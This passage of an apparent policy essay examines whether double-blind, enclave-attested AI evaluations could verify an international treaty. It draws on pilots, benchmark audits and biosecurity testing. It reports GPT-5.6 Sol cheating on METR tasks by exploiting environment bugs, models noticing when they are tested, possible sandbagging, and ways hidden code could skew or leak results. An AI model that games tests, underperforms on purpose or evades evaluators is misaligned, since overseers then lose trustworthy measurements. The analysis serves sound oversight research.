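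Double-blind evaluation is one answer. It puts the weights and the questions together inside an enclave that neither party can look into. Attestable Audits has a similar aim, but in its design a regulator reads the test and agrees to it beforehand. The pilots had no regulator, so each party had to approve the other's code itself, as two rival states would.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this pilot, which was meant to find out whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation on each other's secrets. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio,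 a public biology dataset, in place of the Institute's confidential tests.

Each organisation ran a server that held its asset and a mock version with the same format and interface but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could write evaluation code against the mocks without seeing the real model or questions. The researcher then submitted the code with policies on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Both organisations reviewed the code and policies, could check the enclave's attestation themselves, and signed. The servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave, which combined AMD's enclave technology with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, ran the code, returned the result to the researcher, and shut down.

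Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time reaching an agreement. The 2024 report treats this as its main finding, because more engineering could easily shorten the automated steps. It also lists bureaucratic burden among the things to assess, measured as the time each organisation needed to get permission for the pilot, but gives no figure. Between two governments, getting permission would probably take longest.

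These conditions were easy, because everyone could read all the code, including the model's architecture, and a leak would have harmed nobody. The run also could not have revealed much about a model's knowledge of biology, since a model able to answer 45% of such questions would still get all five wrong about one time in twenty. OpenMined itself writes that the 2024 pilot missed the central milestone of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

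### The 2026 pilot and its unpublished results

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it had reached this milestone. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described on release as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. It was a real trade secret, but not the kind of model that would matter most in a treaty.

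Two evaluators tested it separately. One was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

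Both runs took place on Google's cloud. AVERI's run used an Intel processor and a single H100, each with enclave features. AVERI encrypted its prompts before they entered the enclave, decrypted the answers afterwards and had its own staff grade them. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the answers.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues omits the scores and the number of prompts the evaluators used. AVERI's own pilot report also omits the score, according to MINT Research. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and took no payment for the work. The pilot is good evidence that a large company and an outside evaluator can complete the legal and technical steps, but it doesn't show the public how safe the model is.

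AVERI had people grade the answers after they had left the enclave, so the attestation covers the run that produced the answers but not their scores. If a rival state graded this way under a treaty, the tested state might have to halt training because of answers it could not see and judgements it could not check. If an agreed program graded the answers inside the enclave, the attestation would cover the scores too, but programs also make mistakes. MLCommons names automatic grading of subjective criteria as one source of the considerable variance in AILuminate results. The two states would have to choose between human graders whom only one side trusts and an automatic grader that both know to be unreliable.

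Speed is a smaller problem than it was for Attestable Audits, whose enclave on ordinary processors produced fewer than two words per second. Both pilot reports cite measurements that put the slowdown from H100 enclaves below 5%, though neither reports its own. If that figure holds for long tasks too, the parties have much less practical reason to prefer short question sets. So far, the method has run only on models that fit on one chip. Trask and colleagues name multi-chip clusters as the next step, and the 2024 report warns that information about the model could leak from such clusters in more ways.

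### Approving code that the other side has redacted

An enclave on its own protects one user against the company that owns the machine, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two users of the same machine against each other. Trask and colleagues begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires write a short program that compares two numbers, and both read it. They start an enclave, use its signed hash to check that it is running this program, and send in their balances. The enclave returns the name of the richer one and deletes everything else.

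This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. So each side would have to approve code that it cannot fully read and that might leak that side's secrets.

The solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of ordinary steps. A model's inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer, mostly calls functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. For example, one function adds two arrays of numbers and another multiplies them. The secret is how the developer has combined thousands of these calls. Some library functions can send data over a network, while others only calculate, and anyone can read the public source code to see which is which. The parties can therefore draw up an allow-list of functions that cannot send data out.

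The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The owner of the code blacks out the parts it wants to hide and uploads the complete version to the enclave.
2. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the allow-list.
3. The other party receives the redacted version, with an attestation that the hidden parts passed this check.
4. The other party reads what it can and approves or refuses.
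5. Once both parties have approved all the code, the enclave runs it and sends the result to whomever they chose in advance.

The same check lets an evaluator hide its grading method from the developer, just as it lets the developer hide its inference code from the evaluator.

If the check works as intended, hidden code cannot send the other side's secrets over a network. But the result still has to leave the enclave, and hidden code could slip secrets into it for whoever receives it. A thousand pages of model answers can hide far more than a single score. The rival needs the full answers to interpret a low score, but the tested state has reason to fear that the rival's hidden code would use them to smuggle out information about the weights.

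The 2026 pilot did not fully follow the design. Google's engineers judged that rewriting the model's code using only functions from public libraries would be too much work, so some proprietary functions remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the allow-list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. For that part of the code, it relied on Google's assurance that its prompts would not leak, roughly as evaluators had before.

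### What the allow-list leaves open

A state could use the hidden part of its inference code to make the model less likely to choose certain words when a question concerns pathogens. This takes only arithmetic on arrays, which any usable allow-list must permit because language models consist of little else. The code would pass the check, no question would leak and the attestation would be genuine, but the model would do worse than it could. The rival could use hidden grading code to do the opposite, by counting harmless answers as dangerous.

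So the allow-list is evidence about where data can go, but not about whether the computation measures anything. Trask and colleagues claim that their scheme gives both sides confidence in the "veracity" of an evaluation as well as its privacy, but they define veracity as the machine running the program its user asked for. A machine can meet that standard while running a program that hides what the model can do.

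Evaluators could partly check a commercial model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by sending the same harmless questions to the public version and the enclave, and comparing the answers. A large difference would suggest that the enclave held different weights or that hidden code had interfered. The technical report describes neither this comparison nor any other check that the enclave held the weights Google serves to customers. A state's secret model has no public version, and the comparison would miss code that interfered only with dangerous topics. A safer treaty rule would let the tested state hide its weights but not its inference code. Disclosing the code would reveal a good deal about the model's architecture, and the state might well refuse.

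Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help with very capable models. They write that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which hashes each layer of software as it loads and so can miss later changes. They give the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has signed its report. The enclave would have to keep taking measurements while the test runs to catch such tampering by a model.

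### Refusing a request and lacking the ability

AILuminate would not have answered the treaty's question even with perfect hardware. The benchmark sends a model harmful requests, normally uses other AI models to count the responses that violate a written standard, and grades the system on a five-point scale that starts at Poor. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade means that a system's risk, within the scope of the test, is no higher than that of a set of accessible reference models, not that the system is free of risk. MLCommons also notes that its prompts are deliberately clear-cut and were not written by real users.

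The test therefore measures how a model responds to harmful requests, whereas a treaty on dangerous capabilities requires a measure of the most dangerous thing the model can do. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The test may count a violation when a weak model answers a question about nerve agents and gets the chemistry wrong, yet pass a strong model that can answer correctly but refuses. This ranking makes sense for a company about to release a chatbot, because the public will use the model with its safety training in place. But a state that holds the weights can remove that training, so its rival should worry more about the strong model.

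The double-blind method is not specific to tests of refusal, and Isaac and colleagues expect it to matter most for very sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. But a capability test would require things that the pilots did not. The examiners would want a version of the model without safety training, whose hash would differ from that of the version the state uses. They might also want to read or change the model's internal activations, and Trask and colleagues note that evaluators who do this today generally have the weights. An agent that searches the web needs a network connection, which the allow-list is meant to prevent, so the examiners would have to build a simulated internet inside the enclave, and any simplification in it would make the test less like the real task.

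Elicitation also takes many attempts, because examiners adjust their prompts and tools after seeing each answer. In a double-blind evaluation, both parties have to approve any new code. If each approval took as long as the one in 2024, fifty revisions would require more than 23 hours of joint calls. Reviews between rival states could take longer, because that pilot involved a short program and two organisations that wanted it to succeed. A tested state that hopes for a low score could draw out every review without breaking a rule. The parties could reduce these delays by approving a general program once and then letting the examiners change only the prompts.

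Evaluators question how far even the best of these results generalize. In NPR's report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that moving from a model to a larger system or several agents introduces more sources of variance.

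### How much secrecy improves a test

The best argument that double-blind evaluation improves validity is that it helps prevent contamination, in which a model has already trained on the test questions. Isaac and colleagues compare this to a student who has seen the exam in advance, so a perfect score means little. Trask and colleagues cite two studies to show that the problem is real. They read one, by Xu and colleagues, as strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models. The other, by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that contamination inflates scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Even a sincere promise not to store prompts may fail, because test questions can end up in training data by accident.

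On a safety benchmark such as AILuminate, a model that has trained on the prompts can learn to refuse those requests and look safer than it is. On a capability test under the treaty, accidentally training on the tasks would raise the model's score and might trigger a halt without good reason. The rival has more to fear from a state that deliberately trains its model to fail the tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, a score of 40 triggers a halt, and a model would solve 50 of the tasks. If the state has obtained 30 of them and trained the model to fail those, the model solves half of the remaining 70, scores 35 and avoids the halt.

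Leaks of this kind can cancel most of what attestation achieves. In the earlier example, an attested negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 left the rival with a probability of 0.053 that the model was dangerous. If leaked tasks lowered the sensitivity to 0.6, that probability would be

$$\frac{0.2\times0.4}{0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.80}=0.10,$$

which is nearly as high as the 0.109 that remained with no attestation at all. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rival should care about the secrecy of a test as much as about proof of its execution.

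If the questions stay secret after each run, the evaluator can also give next year's model the same ones and compare the scores directly. Once a company has seen the questions, a careful evaluator must replace them, and the new set may be harder or easier. Research on ImageNet suggested that comparisons between models tend to be more dependable than absolute scores.

All of this supports only one premise of a valid test, that the tested state did not prepare the model for these particular questions. It does not make the tasks more representative of the danger, and a state can still train its model to do badly on the whole subject.

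Secrecy can even make a test worse, because the people with most reason to look for mistakes cannot read it. Google had no way to object that one of AVERI's prompts was ambiguous or that AVERI had misjudged an answer. This matters little when the outcome is a confidential report, but when the outcome is a halt to training, the tested state will want to know whether the questions were fair. Its rival will suspect that it wants to see them for another reason, such as preparing for the test.

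AILuminate offers a partial compromise. Working groups that included people from AVERI wrote the hazard categories and the criteria for a violation. Data providers then wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working groups. Two states could likewise negotiate the criteria openly and keep the questions secret. They could then argue about what counts as serious help with a weapon without seeing the questions. Someone both states trust would still have to confirm that the questions fit the criteria.

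### Chip makers and clouds that answer to a state

The guarantee Trask and colleagues describe fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud. AVERI therefore relied on Intel and NVIDIA for protection against Google, because their chips were meant to keep Google from accessing the machine.

The pilot relied on Google in other ways too. The design calls for outsiders to rebuild the operating system from source and get the same hash. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes for the operating system used in the pilot, but outsiders cannot reproduce those hashes because each build includes private signing keys. The design also calls for each party to verify the attestation itself, but in the pilot Google's services both signed and verified the report. Trask and colleagues disclose both points and plan to return to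 them.

For this pilot, the arrangement was probably good enough. Intel and NVIDIA sell chips to many of Google's competitors and would lose far more from a scandal than they could gain by helping Google read safety prompts. This reasoning is much weaker between states. A government can order a company to cooperate and forbid it to talk about the order, which removes much of the commercial risk. A government also has more reason to make the effort, because it might obtain the weights of a rival's best model or forge a result that lets it keep training its own.

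Some of the gaps are easy to close. The 2024 pilot used verification services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA, but its report notes that anyone could run one, so each state could have its own. The operating system could be rebuilt without private keys. The chip is a harder problem because its lowest layers of software are closed, and only the maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable because those layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use them to target one victim. That is a good reason not to worry about a dishonest operator, but a state with power over the chip maker could order a special batch, or accept a flaw in every chip if no one else knew about it. Enclaves have also had security weaknesses, and the 2024 report credits their discovery with making later versions more mature.

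The danger depends on which state controls the chip maker and which controls the data centre.

| Chip maker answers to | Data centre answers to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tested state | Tested state | The tested state reads the questions or forges a low score |
| Rival | Rival | The rival copies the weights or forges a high score |
| Rival | Tested state | The rival has planted a flaw in the chip, or the tested state breaks into it unaided |
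| Tested state | Rival | The tested state has planted a flaw in the chip, or the rival breaks into it unaided and takes the weights |

When one state controls both, the assumption of no collusion fails completely, because a single government can give both orders. Splitting control restores the assumption to some extent, since the two rivals would have to collude against their own interests. The tested state will strongly prefer the split that lets it keep the data centre, because its rival can replace leaked questions if it discovers the leak, but nobody can take back stolen weights. The tested state can also cut the machine off from outside networks, so that a flaw planted in the chip could leak the weights only through the result.

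The host of the machine can also switch the enclave off. A state that expected a bad result could end the run and blame a power failure. The treaty would therefore have to treat an unfinished run as no result, and limit how often a state's runs may go unfinished.

AVERI grades audits on four levels. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the highest, "treaty-grade", is meant to be robust enough to support international agreements. The technical report does not claim this level for the 2026 pilot. The two pilots depended on clouds and chips from Microsoft, Google, AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which are all American companies. If the United States and China signed such a treaty, China could test its models in its own data centres on American chips, the split arrangement that suits a tested state best. The United States would be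 testing its models in American data centres on American chips, so China would have little reason to believe the attestation. To give China the same assurance, the United States would have to run its most valuable models on chips whose maker it does not control.

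## Results that stay disputed when nobody doubts the run

Even if two rival states agreed on whose chips to trust, they could still disagree about what an attested result means. In several public evaluations from 2026, people disputed what the results meant, but not whether the test had run as reported.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model itself can run. A model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and few longer ones has a horizon of eight hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6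 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The choice of scoring rule changed the result here more than twentyfold, whereas it moved an MMLU score by six points in the Attestable Audits experiment. The last two columns of the table add two hypothetical treaty triggers.

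| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Trigger at 24 hours | Trigger at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No halt | No halt |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Halt | No halt |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Halt | Halt |

All three rows come from the same runs, so an attestation could support any of them. With a trigger at 24 hours, the first two estimates fall on opposite sides of it. But both of their ranges include 24, so neither estimate would settle the question even if the states agreed on the rule.

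Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the task as intended. Counting it as success makes sense if only the outcome matters, as it might to a weapons programme, but the real task may not have the loophole that the model used in the test. Discarding the runs, a seemingly neutral rule, left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the range extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

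METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for an evaluator that doesn't want to overstate what a model can do. Under a treaty, understating it is the more dangerous mistake. The rule favours the tested state, because a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly gets the same mark as one that could not solve it.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is reasonable for an evaluator advising the public about a company's model, but a rival state that did the same would be relying on scores from the state it was trying to check.

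METR could see the problem because it examined the runs and OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw reasoning. An enclave that released only the final time horizon would have hidden both the cheating and the choice of how to count it.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to explore each game, infer its goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gave OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, two scores on the same day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction).

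The best scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. But the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A trigger at 80% would halt training at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter and at no setting with the Standard harness, so the choice of harness alone would decide the finding. With the Standard harness and a trigger at 50%, the effort setting would decide it, because the three highest settings score above 50% and the three lowest do not. The parties also could not assume that more effort always raises the score, because the model scored twice as high with effort set to none as with effort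 set to low.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that makes comparisons fair by treating every company's model alike. OpenAI had argued in July that evaluations should instead use the settings that developers use in practice. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

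OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. Under a treaty, the tested state would want a lower one, so it would defend the neutral, minimal harness and could use ARC Prize's arguments for it, while the rival could quote OpenAI. The right harness depends on what the test is meant to show. A shared minimal harness is a good way to compare models. But the higher score is better evidence of whether a model could give serious help with a weapon, because a state that wanted such help would use the best harness it had. ARC Prize has decided to report both scores from now on. A treaty could require both too, but it would also have to specify which one counts.

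The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a game but takes many actions loses points. This suits a benchmark of learning efficiency, but it would be a poor rule for a weapons test, because a dangerous result matters even if the model takes many actions to reach it.

An attested specification would prevent the common error of comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, made this error by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Anyone who compared the hashes of the two specifications would have noticed the difference.

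### Settling the rules in advance

A treaty negotiator could reply that better drafting would have prevented all these disputes. The specification could count cheating as failure and require examiners to use the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. Each attested run would then give exactly one result, and neither state could pick a favourable rule after seeing the scores.

This is a strong reply, and it is the reason to commit to a full specification. But a specification settles only which number counts. METR already had a standard rule, which gave 11.3 hours, and still would not vouch for that number. If a treaty had adopted the rule, the states would have agreed on the score but still had the same doubts about what the model could do.

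Applying the rule also takes judgement. Someone has to decide whether the task disallowed a particular strategy, and a capable model may try things the drafters never imagined. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two specifications with the same scoring rule could give different results for reasons nobody intended.

Harnesses also go out of date. If two states had committed to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in June, their specification would have lacked the settings that OpenAI showed in July matter so much. They could instead commit to "the best available harness", but then they would have to argue about which one is best each time they tested a model.

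A test specified in detail can also contain mistakes. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has an unusually precise specification. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* sets out the full prompt, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, a forced submission after 660,000, a 30-second limit on running code, and the version numbers of the software libraries. Some of the problems still contained errors.

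### Tests with faulty answers

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of them and assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human reviewers had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

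Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. As with ImageNet, rankings were more stable than scores. Models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version, but scores were higher across the board. It is harder to say how much the errors had lowered any one score. The record on the first version was 50% on the three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the leader on the corrected version reached 87%. But those were different models, so the gap reflects both better mathematics and better answer keys.

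OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the model must change code to resolve a real bug report or feature request, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, with three experts independently reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported.

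At least 59.4% of the 138 problems were faulty. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

The audit focused on problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most about 84%. This limit may partly explain why the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could look like slowing progress. If a treaty had set its trigger at 85%, a model could have been excellent at programming without ever reaching it.

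Other errors pushed scores up. OpenAI found that each frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, so the models had evidently seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. Faulty tests could therefore lower a score while memorised solutions raised it, and nobody could tell from the score which effect was larger.

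OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety also adopted this benchmark to monitor progress, and ran every model with the same setup to make the comparison fair. But by July OpenAI had audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. The model with the best reported pass rate, 80.3%, failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

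The reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Neither group had a stake in the result, as two rival states would. The difference of 49 tasks is nearly 7% of the test, enough to move many scores across a threshold.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model may deliberately underperform on a test, or it may game the scorer to get marks it has not earned. Attestation detects neither.

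A high score is still easier to check, because it comes with completed work. When GPT-5.2 solved one of the nearly impossible programming tasks, OpenAI could see from its reasoning that it was using its knowledge of the software's release notes. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, Epoch AI found that it had apparently used a 2011 preprint as a shortcut. If examiners look for such shortcuts and find none, the completed work is good evidence that the model has the capability.

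A failed attempt leaves no such evidence. Sometimes the logs reveal the cause, as they did when OpenAI traced its low ARC-AGI-3 scores to the harness. But if a log shows no faults, the model may be unable to do the task, may have been poorly elicited, or may be holding back. Models are also increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that if future models misbehaved much less, they might just have learned to evade detection.

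Because a low score is what lets a state continue training, the treaty would rely most on the weaker kind of evidence.

### How common such faults are

FrontierMath and SWE-bench received far more scrutiny than most benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give a broader picture by reviewing 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Then 29 expert reviewers examined the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

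About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used tasks chosen solely because the data were easy to obtain. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model to follow. Nearly every article had a weakness in at least one area.

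The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same article. But its findings about definitions are directly relevant to a treaty. "Serious help with a weapon" is a contested phrase that covers several abilities, such as knowing facts, planning and solving practical problems. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately. If the states did so, they would also have to agree on how to combine the scores, because a model might have one ability and lack another.

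*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

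Two benchmarks for the same concept can agree only weakly and both be reasonable, because they may define the concept differently. Strong agreement between benchmarks for different concepts is the greater concern for a treaty. If a test meant to measure help with weapons mostly measured general ability, it would trigger a halt for any sufficiently strong model. The rival might welcome that, but the tested state could reasonably say it had never agreed to a limit on general ability.

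### Correcting a committed test

The two states would hash their test to stop either side from changing it when the scores become inconvenient. But an honest correction changes the hash just as tampering does. If two states had committed to the first version of FrontierMath, they would have received genuine attestations of scores based on faulty problems, and the corrected version would have counted as a different test. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark. A treaty based on that benchmark could have let many training runs continue in that time.

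The agreement therefore needs a rule for revising the tests, and the states would have opposite interests in how it works. The FrontierMath corrections raised scores, so a tested state would have had a reason to veto them. A rival that could make corrections alone could choose the ones that push a particular model over the threshold. To reduce this temptation, the states could decide on corrections before anyone sees the next model's scores and apply each correction to both sides.

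When a test is corrected, its threshold has to change too. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and 20 of them reject correct answers. A reference model that both states consider safe can solve 60% of the tasks when they are graded correctly. It scores 48 on the faulty test, so the states set the trigger for a halt at 55. On the corrected test, the same model would score 60 and trigger a halt. The states would have to rerun it and set a new threshold, so even an uncontroversial correction reopens the most sensitive part of the negotiation.

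A correction can also introduce new errors. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines a common check of whether a benchmark is valid. An auditor edits the test questions, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes changing the right answer, and sees whether the scores change only when they should. The researchers applied this method to five safety benchmarks with two small open models, and recorded every failure in their own software that would not have shown in the published numbers.

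They found five kinds of fault. In one case, a different part of the software built the final prompts, so the edits never reached the model and would have appeared to make no difference. In another, a model appeared to score 99% for fairness because the software had marked the stereotyped sentences as the correct answers. A third fault made the scoring program fail to detect the answers it was meant to find, so it gave most items the same default verdict. The researchers had introduced that fault while repairing an earlier one.

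None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark reached the study's highest grade of evidence, because two of the six required checks were still only proposals. This does not mean that the benchmarks are invalid. Li and colleagues stress that a single case study cannot show how common such failures are. But all of these programs ran without crashing, and an enclave could have attested each misleading result.

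They recommend that auditors publish a record of each fault, covering how the wrong numbers looked, who or what found the error, how the repair changed the result, and which faults remain. Two states could require such a record for every revision and keep the old version for comparison, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. They would still have to decide what happens to earlier findings. If a correction shows that a model should have triggered a halt four months ago, the state may have trained two successors since then. A correction could also show that a halt was unjustified, after the state has already lost time it cannot recover.

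## Testing for help with biological weapons

A test with correct answers and an agreed scoring rule can still measure the wrong thing. Help with biological weapons is a useful case because developers already act on the results of such tests, much as parties to a treaty would. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

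Evaluators use four main kinds of evidence. From least to most like the real danger, they are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, troubleshooting questions written by experts, harmless proxy tasks, and controlled trials in which people do laboratory work with a model's help.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

A multiple-choice test measures what a model knows about biology, and it is the easiest kind of test to attest because each answer is a single letter. But to conclude from a high score that the model would really help would-be attackers, the parties must assume that a lack of facts is holding those attackers back. Bengio and colleagues note that such information is already on the internet, and they cite experts who think that getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles.

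Troubleshooting questions ask what went wrong in an experiment or how to fix it. They test the practical knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Models do very well on them. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, experts averaged 22%. Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, scored 58%, according to its system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a model.

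The answers are again short, so an enclave can cover this kind of test just as well. But the parties now have to assume that an untrained user could ask the question as precisely as the expert who wrote it and tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often use these scores to predict how useful a model is to novices, who may not know enough to do either.

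A small experiment shows how much a model's help depends on the person asking. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a biological threat that he and other scientists had analysed but not yet published, so no model could have trained on the answer. He asked twelve biologists who did not know about the threat to predict its consequences. Ten of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and averaged 28 points out of 100. The two who had only web search averaged 43, and an old public article scored 36. Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal any of the answer, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model questioned the same way scored 5.

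The study covered one threat and very few people, AI models did the grading, and Esvelt could not rule out having given hints. Still, if a treaty had set its trigger at 50 points, whether the trigger was met would have depended on who wrote the prompts.

### Why evaluators use harmless tasks

The most direct test would be to see whether people can make a weapon with a model's help, but nobody can run it openly. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, risk breaking national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The results may also be harmful to share, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Evaluators therefore often use proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising medicines.

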